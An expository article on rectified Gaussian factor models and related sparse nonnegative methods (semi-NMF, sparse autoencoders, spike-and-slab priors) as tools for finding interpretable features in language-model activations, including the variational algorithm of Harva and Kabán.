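# Rectified factor models as a source of sparse, nonnegative features for interpreting neural networks

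## Network activations, features and factor models

A rectified factor model is a statistical model that describes each data point, a list of numbers, as a weighted sum of directions plus noise. The directions are the same for all the data. The weights, or factors, are Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with negative values replaced by zero, so each factor is either absent or present to some positive degree.

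Rectified factor models might be useful for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret directly. A common way to make sense of them is to rewrite each list as a short sum of recurring pieces, and a rectified factor model would produce sums of that kind. Nobody seems to have published a fit of exactly this model to a network's activations, so the case for or against it has to come from the mathematics and from experiments on closely related methods.

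### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. For one input, such as one token (a word or piece of a word), a layer produces a list of d numbers called the activation vector, x. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open language model from Meta, d is about 4,000 for the vector that passes from layer to layer.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two main places to collect such vectors. One is the residual stream, a running total to which every component of the network adds its output. The other is inside the MLP blocks. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. "Neurons" usually means the entries just after the nonlinear function. The original transformer used ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces all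 others with zero, so (1.3, −0.4, 2.1) becomes (1.3, 0, 2.1). Many newer networks use other functions.

Neural networks would be easiest to interpret if each neuron had one meaning. Early work on image networks looked for such neurons, partly inspired by the idea in neuroscience that the single neuron is the brain's basic working unit, but the pattern mostly didn't hold. Researchers found neurons in both artificial networks and animal brains that respond to several kinds of things, usually called polysemantic neurons (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing only that this neuron is active tells a researcher very little about the input.

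There is a further reason not to expect meaningful neurons in the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each coordinate separately, which gives individual coordinates a special status. No operation in the residual stream treats coordinates separately in this way, so a meaningful direction there could point anywhere.

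### Features as directions

Researchers therefore moved from neurons to directions. A feature, in the sense used here, is a property of the input that the network represents, and the working hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ

Each aⱼ is a direction, or atom, and the full set of atoms is the dictionary. The weights s₁, …, sₖ are the code for this input. Under the hypothesis, the code is also sparse, meaning that most weights are zero for any one input. For example, the activation vector for a token in a French rental contract might have nonzero weights on an atom for French text, an atom for legal language and a handful of others, while thousands of atoms for chess, cooking or Python code have zero weight.

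So far the weights can have either sign, as they do in the sum Barez and colleagues write. Requiring them to be nonnegative is an extra assumption, and its appeal is mostly intuitive, because it's hard to say what "minus two units of French" would be. But some properties have natural opposites, such as praise and blame, and a nonnegative code would need two atoms for each such pair.

There is decent support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have directions. Simple classifiers can detect many concepts from an activation vector, each with one weighted sum, and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. But Barez and colleagues list a good number of counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly and features spread over several subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds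 in some settings, which seems about right.

A factor model also requires a choice of how many atoms to allow. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more than d features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This would explain polysemantic neurons, since many feature directions would then have a component along each neuron's axis. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

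### Factor analysis and the rotation problem

Statisticians have used almost the same equation for nearly a century. Psychologists developed factor analysis to find a few meaningful causes behind many measurements. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) gives the example of students who take an exam with d questions. Two hidden abilities, linguistic and logical-mathematical, might account for most of the pattern in the scores. In a neural network, each token corresponds to a student, and each coordinate of the activation vector corresponds to an exam question.

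The model is

x = As + n

The matrix A has d rows and k columns. Statisticians call its entries loadings, and its columns are the atoms introduced earlier. The vector s holds the k hidden factors, and n is noise, with an independent Gaussian error for each coordinate. In the textbook version, the factors are also independent Gaussian variables, with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are far fewer factors than coordinates.

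The Gaussian assumption causes a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret the columns of A. Take two factors and rotate them by an angle θ, using the 2-by-2 matrix R with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Replace A with AR and s with Rᵀs, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The two rotations cancel, so the product As doesn't change. At 45 degrees the new atoms and factors are

a₁′ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and a₂′ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

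s₁′ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and s₂′ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

Multiplying out a₁′s₁′ + a₂′s₂′ gives back a₁s₁ + a₂s₂. If a₁ stands for French and a₂ for legal language, the new atoms are "French plus legal" and "legal minus French". A French text with no legal content, s = (2, 0), has the new code (1.41, −1.41). This code is a much worse description for a human, but it produces the same vector.

If the factors are Gaussian, their distribution can't reveal which description is right. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so the rotated factors are also independent standard Gaussians. Both versions of the model therefore assign the same probability to every possible dataset, and more data can't distinguish them.

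This matters little for compression or prediction, but a lot for interpretation, which tries to explain the directions themselves. Anderson and Rubin formalized the problem in 1956, and Rohe and Zeng quote a later statistician who reacted by asking, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe two ways to resolve the rotational ambiguity. The first is to restrict the loadings, for example by requiring that some coordinates depend on only one factor. The second is to change the distribution of the factors. A model can do both. The second option relies on Maxwell's theorem, which says that among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data therefore contain information about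 the right axes.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the best-known method that uses this fact. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, gives the standard guarantee that ICA can recover the factors up to their order, sign and scale. The guarantee requires as many factors as coordinates, but the superposition hypothesis predicts that activations have more factors than coordinates.

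### Nonnegative factorizations and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers more often use methods that minimise an error without a probability model. The columns of the matrix X are N activation vectors, the columns of the matrix S are their codes, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) looks for atoms and codes that are both free of negative numbers:

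minimise ‖X − AS‖² subject to A ≥ 0 and S ≥ 0

Lee and Seung (2000) gave a simple update procedure for this objective in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. NMF only suits data without negative entries, because sums of nonnegative pieces are nonnegative. It can work on the output of a ReLU, but not on the residual stream, which has entries of both signs.

Semi-NMF drops the constraint on the atoms and keeps the one on the codes:

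minimise ‖X − AS‖² subject to S ≥ 0

*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) arrives at semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) from clustering. K-means clustering assigns each data point to one cluster and represents the point by that cluster's centre. It has the same objective as semi-NMF, but each point's code must be a single 1 with zeros everywhere else. Semi-NMF lets the weights take any nonnegative value, and several can be positive at once. On a small matrix of seven data points with mixed signs, semi-NMF with two factors had an error of 0.27944. The singular value decomposition, which has no sign constraints and reaches the lowest error possible with two factors, had an error of 0.27940. Requiring nonnegative codes barely increased the error in this toy example, but the increase could be larger on real activations.

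Nonnegative codes are not necessarily very sparse. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies semi-NMF to models that handle both images and text. It adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights, on the grounds that any one input should contain only a few concepts. Finding the code of a new input then requires minimising ‖x − As‖² plus the penalty over s ≥ 0.

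A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with a formula. It is a small network with an encoder, which computes the code in one pass, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector:

minimise the average of ‖x − As − b‖² + λ(s₁ + … + sₖ), where s = ReLU(Wx + c)

Training adjusts the matrices A and W and the offsets b and c together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, includes a version with separate encoder and decoder matrices like this one. The ReLU keeps the weights nonnegative and makes many of them exactly zero, and the penalty increases the number of zeros. Designers usually fix the length of each atom, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the weights and lengthening the atoms to compensate, with no gain in sparsity.

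SAEs are attractive in practice because they are fast, whereas a separate search for every activation vector takes a lot of computation with modern language models. SAE dictionaries also tend to be very large. Shu and colleagues mention SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,000 and 128,000 atoms, 8 and 32 times the length of the activation vector.

Unlike these objectives, a factor model specifies how likely a given weight is to be zero and how uncertain an inferred code is. This is the main thing a rectified factor model would add to semi-NMF. The two are otherwise very similar, with atoms of either sign, nonnegative codes, and a squared error that corresponds to Gaussian noise.

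### What counts as interpretable

All of these methods return atoms, whether or not they mean anything. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a network into breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. For features, the check usually consists of two tests. A short description should predict when the feature is active, and changing the feature should change the network's output as the description implies.

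Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, ran both tests on semi-NMF features from MLP blocks, using a fairly typical set-up. For the first test, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the texts that most strongly activate a feature and writes a description. The researchers generate five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they record the highest cosine similarity between the feature's direction and any token's activation vector. They then average these values within each group, divide the average for the fitting sentences by the average for the neutral ones, and take the natural logarithm. Averages of 0.6 and 0.3 would give a score of log 2, or about 0.69, and equal averages would give 0.

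For the second test, they give the model the opening words "I think that" and change the feature's strength while the model continues the sentence. They try seven strengths with both signs and generate eight continuations for each combination, 112 in all. GPT-4o-mini then grades the continuations from 0 to 2 on how well they express the described concept, and separately on fluency. The fluency grade is needed because a strong enough push in almost any direction will turn the text into nonsense.

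The tests catch different failures. A feature could track French text perfectly while the rest of the network doesn't use it, and only the second test would reveal this. But the second test is somewhat lenient, because it counts only each feature's best result over the fourteen combinations of strength and sign. A direction that passes also may not be the only place where the network represents a concept. For example, researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests with a single direction, but Barez and colleagues caution that there may be other structures for refusal that nobody has found. They also allow that a network may use concepts people have no words for. A feature for such a concept would fail the first test even if the method had found something real.

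The fitting method must choose a direction before anyone can test it, so the rotation problem matters here too. In the French example, the original code was (2, 0) and the rotated code was (1.41, −1.41). Requiring nonnegative factors rules out the rotated code because its second entry is negative. Assuming that many factor values are exactly zero also favors the original code, because the rotated code has no zeros.

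Rohe and Zeng show more generally that if a factor is zero more than five-sixths of the time, it must have heavier tails than a Gaussian, in the sense that its kurtosis is above 3. If the factors are also independent, Varimax, a rotation method from the 1950s, can in principle find the right axes.

For finding hidden factors, zeros seem to matter more than sign. Hyvärinen gives the example of objects that weigh about 1 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. Their masses are all positive, but this is useless for finding the factors because none of the values are near zero. A distribution with many values at or close to zero does help, and a rectified Gaussian can have that shape.

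Still, recovering the axes of a statistical model doesn't guarantee finding directions that pass the two tests. Recovering the axes depends on whether activations behave as the model assumes, while passing the tests depends on whether the network's own features behave that way too. This leaves open whether factors that are nonnegative and often exactly zero would be the features that interpretability researchers are looking for.

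## The rectified Gaussian and the distributions confused with it

Whether a nonnegative factor can be exactly zero depends on its distribution. Researchers have used the name "rectified Gaussian" for two easily confused distributions that both start from a Gaussian, but only one of them allows exact zeros.

### Replacing negative values or discarding them

If r is a Gaussian variable with mean m and standard deviation σ, then s = max(0, r) has a rectified Gaussian distribution. If m = 0, replacing the negative values in 1,000 draws of r with zero gives about 500 zeros and 500 positive numbers. The truncated Gaussian comes from discarding the negative values instead, which leaves about 500 positive numbers and no zeros.

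In symbols, φ is the density of the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The rectified Gaussian has

P(s = 0) = Φ(−m/σ), and density (1/σ) φ((s − m)/σ) for s > 0

and the truncated Gaussian has

P(s = 0) = 0, and density φ((s − m)/σ) / (σ Φ(m/σ)) for s > 0

The truncated and rectified Gaussians have the same shape above zero. Dividing the truncated density by Φ(m/σ) scales it up so that its total probability is 1. In the rectified Gaussian, the positive part keeps its original total probability, Φ(m/σ), and the remaining probability is concentrated at exactly zero, forming a point mass.

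Suppose a factor represents legal language. Under a rectified Gaussian, its value can be zero for most tokens, whereas a truncated Gaussian makes it positive for every token, even if only slightly. Every token would then also have positive values for chess, cooking and every other factor in the dictionary.

### How one name came to cover both

Both meanings go back to the 1990s. Socci, Lee and Seung, in *The Rectified Gaussian Distribution*, defined theirs for a whole vector of nonnegative variables, with density proportional to exp(−βE(x)), where

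E(x) = ½xᵀAx − bᵀx

The rectified Gaussian of a single variable is a truncated Gaussian, but with several interacting variables it can also have several peaks, whereas an ordinary Gaussian has only one. This is possible because ruling out negative values lets the matrix A take forms that no ordinary Gaussian allows. In one two-variable example, the peaks are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one variable is usually large while the other is near zero. Although each peak contains a zero, the probability that a random draw contains an exact zero is itself zero.

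Socci and colleagues also mention a different version that Hinton and Ghahramani had recently introduced. It applies to one variable at a time and has a "singularity at the origin", which is the point mass. In *Hierarchical Non-linear Factor Analysis and Topographic Maps*, Ghahramani and Hinton explain that they wanted the point mass because an image can contain several objects at once. A model therefore needs a large pool of factors, any subset of which can be in use while the others are exactly zero. Interpretability researchers now want something very close to this from a dictionary.

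Harva and Kabán (2006), in *Variational Learning for Rectified Factor Analysis*, use both the truncated Gaussian and the distribution of max(0, r), where r is Gaussian, and give them separate symbols. They acknowledge in a footnote that either could be called the rectified Gaussian, and they use the name for the truncated one. Confusingly, their rectified factor analysis model uses max(0, r).

Harva and Kabán's motive was also nearly the reverse of Ghahramani and Hinton's. They wanted to allow factors that are usually well above zero. Earlier models with truncated Gaussian factors usually fixed m at zero, because a full Bayesian treatment of m was intractable, and with m = 0 small values are always the most likely. Using max(0, r) made larger typical values possible. One of their artificial test factors has m = 1 and σ = 0.2, so the point mass at zero, which is incidental for such a factor,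 has a probability of less than one in a million.

The term "rectified Gaussian" is still used in different senses. Nalci, Fedorov and colleagues (2016) use it for the truncated Gaussian in *Rectified Gaussian Scale Mixtures and the Sparse Non-Negative Least Squares Problem*. Lu and Ye (2022), in *Flexible and Hierarchical Prior for Bayesian Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use "rectified-normal" for a Gaussian density multiplied by an exponential density, exp(−λs), and rescaled. Completing the square shows that this is also a truncated Gaussian, with m − λσ² in place of m.

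*Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026) and *Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) both use the name "rectified Gaussian" for max(0, r). Kuang, Dagade and colleagues train image networks to produce outputs with this distribution. They cite Socci and colleagues as one of its origins, although that version has no point mass at zero. Readers therefore need the formula, not just the name, to tell whether a model can produce exact zeros.

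### The probability of zero

A rectified Gaussian factor is zero whenever r ≤ 0. Subtracting m and dividing by σ turns r into a standard Gaussian variable, so the factor is zero with probability Φ(−m/σ), which depends only on the ratio m/σ.

The table applies this to a dictionary of 32,000 atoms in which every factor has the same ratio. The last two columns describe a factor's values when it is active (above zero). These values follow a truncated Gaussian with mean m + σφ(m/σ)/Φ(m/σ).

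| m/σ | Probability of zero | Average number active out of 32,000 | Mean active value | Standard deviation of active values, as a share of their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 31,272 | 2.06σ | 46% |
| 0 | 50% | 16,000 | 0.80σ | 76% |
| −1.28 | 90% | 3,200 | 0.47σ | 87% |
| −2.33 | 99% | 320 | 0.34σ | 92% |
| −3.09 | 99.9% | 32 | 0.28σ | 94% |

If the mean before rectification is zero, half of all factors are active on average for each token, which is far too many for a sparse code. Two sets of artificial activations give a rough idea of how much sparsity researchers consider realistic. In its basic setting, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,072 atoms with about 60 active at a time. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 with about 34 active. If all factors were equally common, the ratios of mean to standard deviation before rectification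 would be about −2.1 and −2.9.

The ratio m/σ also affects whether the data can reveal the right axes. Rohe and Zeng's condition for heavy tails, that a factor is zero more than five-sixths of the time, holds when m is below about −0.97σ. By contrast, a factor with m = 5σ is almost an ordinary Gaussian. Rotating two such factors slightly would barely change the distribution of the data, so part of the rotation problem returns.

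### Why a rare factor can't be reliably strong

The main limit of this prior, visible in the table, is that a single ratio, m/σ, determines both how often a factor is active and what its active values look like. Making a factor rarer requires moving m further below zero relative to σ, which leaves only the far end of the bell curve above zero, where most values are small. Similarly, most people taller than two metres are only slightly taller.

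The algebra shows what shape is left over. If m is negative, the density of an active value s is proportional to

exp(−(s + |m|)²/(2σ²)) = exp(−m²/(2σ²)) · exp(−|m|s/σ²) · exp(−s²/(2σ²))

The first term on the right doesn't depend on s, the second has the shape of an exponential distribution with mean σ²/|m|, and the third stays close to 1 as long as s is small compared with σ. At 0.1% activity, |m| is 3.09σ and a typical active value is 0.28σ, where the third term is 0.96, so the active values are very nearly exponential. The third term lowers their mean to 0.28σ, from the 0.32σ of a pure exponential.

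The average strength is a small multiple of σ, but a larger σ or a longer atom can raise it to any level. The spread then grows in proportion. At 0.1% activity, the standard deviation is always 94% of the mean, so faint activations are always the most common.

The features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark are distributed very differently. Their base firing probabilities go down to 0.05%, while their mean strengths are between 4 and 5, with standard deviations mostly around 0.5. Consider a feature that is active 0.05% of the time, with mean strength 4 and standard deviation 0.5. A rectified Gaussian matches this frequency if m = −3.29σ, and it also matches the mean strength if σ ≈ 15.2 and therefore m ≈ −49.9. But the standard deviation of its active values is then about 3.8 instead of 0.5, and about a fifth of them are below 1, whereas the actual feature's strength is practically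 never that low when it is active.

The harm depends on the evidence in the activation vector. Under the fitted prior, a strength just above zero is only about 2.5 times as likely as a strength of 4, so a clear activation could easily outweigh the preference for small values. The prior is less useful for faint signals, because it treats them as typical when they are probably noise, given that the real feature is either off or strong.

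Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it's hard to say how common such features are. The benchmark's strengths are a design choice, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the overall length of the artificial activation vectors to that of activation vectors from Pythia-160m, a small language model. Trained sparse autoencoders provide a little evidence. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that a learned feature's activation values often have several peaks, especially in early layers. A rectified Gaussian has at most one peak above zero, and none if the factor is active less than half the time. But the autoencoder's encoder computes those values, so the peaks may partly come from the method.

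### Priors that separate frequency from strength

The obvious repair is to decide separately whether a factor is active and how strong it is. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior:

s = 0 with probability 1 − π, and s is a draw from the slab with probability π

A spike-and-slab distribution mixes a point mass at zero, the spike, with a second distribution, the slab. *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) allows any other distribution as the slab. The rectified Gaussian is then a special case in which the slab is a truncated Gaussian and π, the probability of drawing from the slab, is fixed at Φ(m/σ). Letting π vary freely removes the link between how often a feature is active and how strongly it activates.

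Both sets of artificial activations have this form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first decide whether a feature fires, then draw its strength as max(0, μ + σε), where ε is a standard Gaussian variable. Choi and colleagues draw strengths from a log-normal distribution with mean 1. They vary the firing frequencies, from equal for all features to a long tail of rare ones, without changing the strength distribution. If a rectified Gaussian alone had determined both firing and strength, changing the frequencies would also have changed the shape of the strength distribution.

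The slab still has to suit the feature. *Sparse Factor Analysis for Learning and Content Analytics* (2013) puts an exponential slab on nonnegative loadings instead of factors. An exponential slab would add almost nothing for rare factors, since the active values of a rarely active rectified Gaussian are already nearly exponential. *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) uses a Gaussian slab with an adjustable mean. With mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, this slab can describe the benchmark feature almost perfectly, but it doesn't rule out negative values for other factors.

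Some slabs make faint values unlikely. In a model of brain connectivity, *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes* (2026) multiplies a zero-centred Gaussian density by the square of the coefficient, so the density is zero at zero and low nearby. The full prior allows both signs and uses a narrow Gaussian as its spike. Keeping only the positive half of the slab would give values with a standard deviation of 42% of their mean, which is a narrower spread than the exponential's but still much wider than the benchmark feature's.

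Another option, closer to the original model, is to replace the single Gaussian behind r with a mixture of several, as Harva and Kabán suggest. For the benchmark feature, r could come from a Gaussian with mean −10 and standard deviation 1 in 99.95% of cases, and from one with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5 in the rest. After rectification, the first component produces only zeros and the second produces the strong activations. More components could produce several peaks. A two-part mixture requires estimating five parameters per factor instead of two. Nalci and colleagues describe an earlier method that combines a point mass with, for example, three nonnegative Gaussian components, and they avoid this design partly because it has so many parameters to infer together.

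The rectified generalized Gaussian of Kuang and colleagues changes the shape of the bell curve instead. The density of an active value is proportional to

exp(−|s − m|ᵖ/(pσᵖ))

and the probability below zero again becomes a point mass. Setting p = 2 gives the rectified Gaussian, and p = 1 gives a rectified Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With p = 1 and negative m, the active values are exactly exponential with mean σ, whatever the value of m. Moving m then changes only the frequency, and 0.1% activity requires m ≈ −6.2σ.

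This weakens the link but doesn't remove it. The bell is symmetric around m for every p, so a factor that is active less than half the time must have a negative m, and its density above zero can only fall. Any such density is a mix of uniform distributions that start at zero, so its standard deviation is at least 1/√3, or 58%, of its mean. The benchmark feature's standard deviation is 12.5% of its mean, so no choice of p can represent it.

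The exponential prior has density λ exp(−λs) for s ≥ 0 and no point mass, so a draw from it is never exactly zero. Its single parameter, λ, sets both the mean and the standard deviation to 1/λ. Nalci and colleagues show that the exponential is a mixture of truncated Gaussians with m = 0 and different values of σ.

Semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty implicitly uses an exponential prior. The negative logarithm of the prior's density is λs plus a constant, so with Gaussian noise, finding the most probable code means minimising the same objective as penalised semi-NMF. The most probable code can contain exact zeros even though they have zero probability under the prior.

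## The rectified factor model and how it is fitted

Harva and Kabán's rectified factor analysis puts rectified Gaussian factors into an ordinary factor model and learns each factor's distribution from the data along with the atoms. For a data vector x with d coordinates, the model is

x = A max(0, r) + n

The factors are s = max(0, r), with the maximum taken separately for each of the k entries of r. Each rⱼ is Gaussian with its own mean mⱼ and precision ρⱼ (1 divided by the variance). The noise is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and a separate precision τᵢ for each coordinate.

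The model is Bayesian, so these parameters have probability distributions of their own:

mⱼ ~ N(0, 100)

ρⱼ, τᵢ ~ Gamma(1, 0.0001)

aᵢⱼ ~ N(0, 1), truncated at zero

Here N(0, 100) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 100, and the gamma distribution is a standard choice for positive quantities. The first two lines are deliberately vague so that the data determine the values. The third makes every loading nonnegative. This suits measurements such as the brightness of galaxies, but not residual-stream activations, which have entries of both signs. An ordinary Gaussian in the third line would allow loadings of both signs and slightly simplify the algorithm.

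### Why the model rectifies a Gaussian

A truncated Gaussian prior makes m hard to learn. The truncated density has Φ(m/σ) in its denominator, and with N data vectors this term appears N times in the posterior of m (its distribution given the data), which then has no simple formula. If m = 0, the term is ½ for any σ and the problem disappears, so earlier models fixed m at 0.

Another solution is to estimate m as a single number and ignore the uncertainty about it. Harva and Kabán decided against this because it produces overconfident estimates and rules out the principled model comparison that a full Bayesian treatment allows.

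They instead moved the maximum from the prior into the equation for x. The variable r then has an ordinary Gaussian prior, whose scaling term doesn't involve m, so the textbook formulas for learning a Gaussian's mean and precision apply. The kink at zero now complicates only the posterior of r, which is still manageable.

Harva and Kabán aimed to relax sparsity, so nothing in the model favours zeros. The prior for mⱼ is symmetric around zero, whereas a sparse dictionary would need mⱼ to be several standard deviations below zero for nearly every factor. The model can represent such values, but they designed and tested it for factors that are not sparse.

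### Approximating the posterior

Fitting the model means finding the posterior over all the unknowns. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for large k, even if A and the other parameters are known and only one code is unknown. Each rⱼ can be positive or negative, so there are 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive factors, and the posterior has a separate Gaussian piece for each. With 32,000 factors, the number of pieces has more than 9,600 digits.

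Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, q, and brings q as close to it as possible. Harva and Kabán use a fully factorised q, which treats all the unknowns as independent of each other:

q(θ) = q(θ₁) q(θ₂) q(θ₃) …

The list θ contains every loading, every precision, every mean and the value of every rⱼ for every data vector. A quantity called the evidence bound measures how good q is:

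B(q) = E[log p(X, θ)] − E[log q(θ)] ≤ log p(X)

E denotes an average under q. The right-hand side is the log evidence, the log probability of the data after averaging over all the unknowns. The two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the exact posterior. This divergence is a standard measure of mismatch, so raising B improves the approximation.

The algorithm updates one component of q at a time and holds the rest fixed. The best choice for θᵢ satisfies

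log q(θᵢ) = E[log p(X, θ)] + constant

where the average is over all the other unknowns. No update can lower B, so the procedure converges, but possibly only to a local optimum, as Nolan, Harva and colleagues note in *A data-driven Bayesian approach for finding young stellar populations in early-type galaxies*.

A factorised q treats the factors as independent given the data, which is inaccurate when atoms overlap. Suppose two atoms point in similar directions and the activation vector points that way too. If one factor is large, the other has nothing left to account for. Hinton and Ghahramani (1997), in *Generative Models for Discovering Sparse Distributed Representations*, describe this as explaining away, where two factors that are independent in the model become negatively correlated once the data are known. A factorised q can't represent this correlation. Each update still subtracts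 the average contribution of the other factors, so a larger value for one factor reduces the other, but q can concentrate on one explanation and understate the uncertainty.

It also helps that q usually settles near one peak of the posterior, because its averages then describe distinct atoms. Relabeling the factors doesn't change the model, so the exact posterior has k! equivalent peaks, and averaging over all of them would blend the atoms together.

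### The posterior of one factor

The unusual step in the algorithm is the update for a single rⱼ and a single data vector. It starts by subtracting what the other factors contribute on average:

eᵢ = xᵢ − Σ E[aᵢₗ] E[sₗ], summed over all l ≠ j

Two numbers then summarise how much of atom j the remainder contains:

v = 1 / Σᵢ E[τᵢ] E[aᵢⱼ²]

u = v Σᵢ E[τᵢ] E[aᵢⱼ] eᵢ

Roughly, u is the factor value that best fits the remainder, and v is the variance of that estimate. Noisy coordinates have low precision τᵢ, so they have little effect on the estimate. u can be negative even though the factor is constrained to be nonnegative.

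Write m = E[mⱼ] and w = 1/E[ρⱼ] for the prior mean and variance, and N(y; μ, c) for the density at y of a Gaussian with mean μ and variance c. The update is then

q(r) ∝ N(u; max(0, r), v) · N(r; m, w)

Below zero, max(0, r) is always 0, so the first term is constant. The data contain no information about how negative r is, and q keeps the shape of the prior there. Above zero, the product of the two Gaussians is another Gaussian. The posterior therefore has two pieces:

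| | Weight | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| r < 0 (factor inactive) | N(u; 0, v) | m | w |
| r > 0 (factor active) | N(u; m, v + w) | μ = c(u/v + m/w) | c = 1/(1/v + 1/w) |

Each piece is a Gaussian cut off at zero. Multiplying its weight by the share of that Gaussian on the correct side of zero gives the piece's total:

inactive: N(u; 0, v) Φ(−m/√w)

active: N(u; m, v + w) Φ(μ/√c)

Dividing the first total by their sum gives the probability that the factor is exactly zero. In an example from Harva and Kabán with u = 1.1, v = 0.17, m = −1.5 and w = 1.2, that probability falls from 91% under the prior to about 47%. The other updates use only the averages of r, r², s and s² from this step, which also have exact formulas.

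An earlier method, from *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (Frey and Hinton, 1998), restricts q(r) to a single Gaussian, which can't match a distribution with two different pieces. Finding the best Gaussian also takes a numerical search. In Harva and Kabán's example, this search had two local optima, so it could end at the worse one. The two-piece posterior is more accurate and needs no search.

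### Atoms, noise and the number of factors

The update for a loading is close to an ordinary regression of the remainder on the factor. If t numbers the data vectors, q(aᵢⱼ) is a truncated Gaussian with variance V and mean M before truncation, where

V = 1 / (1 + E[τᵢ] Σₜ E[sⱼₜ²])

M = V E[τᵢ] Σₜ E[sⱼₜ] eᵢₜ

The 1 in the first formula comes from the prior and pulls the loading slightly towards zero. The algorithm is easy to adapt to atoms of either sign. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, V and M stay the same and the truncation disappears. The factor update doesn't change, because it uses only the averages of aᵢⱼ and aᵢⱼ².

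The noise precision of coordinate i has a gamma distribution with mean

E[τᵢ] = (N/2 + 1) / (½ Σₜ E[(xᵢₜ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼₜ)²] + 0.0001)

With many data vectors, this is 1 divided by the average squared error in that coordinate. The update for ρⱼ has the same form, with rⱼₜ − mⱼ in place of the error. The mean of each factor before rectification is

E[mⱼ] = E[ρⱼ] Σₜ E[rⱼₜ] / (0.01 + N E[ρⱼ])

which is practically the average of E[rⱼₜ] over the data.

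This last update would be slow for the rare factors that interpretability researchers want. When a factor is inactive, E[rⱼₜ] comes almost entirely from the prior, so it is close to the old value of m. If the factor is active on only one token in 1,000, nearly every term in the average is close to that old value. Even if σ is already correct and the tokens that activate the factor are known with certainty, the formulas imply that each round closes only about 1% of the remaining gap between m and its final value.

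Harva and Kabán choose the number of factors, k, by fitting the model for several values of k and keeping the one with the highest bound B. An extra factor usually reduces the error, which raises B, but describing the factor's values lowers B. B can therefore fall when the factor reduces the error only slightly.

The number of factors with the highest B isn't necessarily the number of real features. *A note on variational Bayesian factor analysis* (2009) examines this way of choosing the number of factors when the factors are ordinary Gaussians. It finds that the method penalises models more heavily than the Bayesian information criterion, a common score for trading fit against complexity, and performs poorly when the noise is low. Rectified factors might behave differently.

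### The algorithm and its cost

Keeping a running remainder e for each data vector avoids recalculating the sum over all other factors every time. The complete procedure is then:

```
start with random codes and loadings
repeat until B stops rising:
    for each factor j:
        v[j] = 1 / Σᵢ E[τᵢ] E[aᵢⱼ²]
    for each data vector x:
        e = x − Σⱼ E[aⱼ] E[sⱼ]
        for each factor j:
            e = e + E[aⱼ] E[sⱼ]
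            u = v[j] · Σᵢ E[τᵢ] E[aᵢⱼ] eᵢ
            find the two-piece posterior of rⱼ
            save the averages of rⱼ, rⱼ², sⱼ and sⱼ²
            e = e − E[aⱼ] E[sⱼ]
    update every loading aᵢⱼ
    update every noise precision τᵢ
    update every mean mⱼ and precision ρⱼ
repeat for other random starts and other values of k
keep the fit with the highest B
```

For one data vector, each factor requires a few operations per coordinate, so a round takes time proportional to d × k. Nolan and colleagues likewise report that the total time grows in proportion to the number of factors, coordinates and data vectors. Once the atoms are known, finding the code of a new activation vector requires only repeating the inner loop until the values settle.

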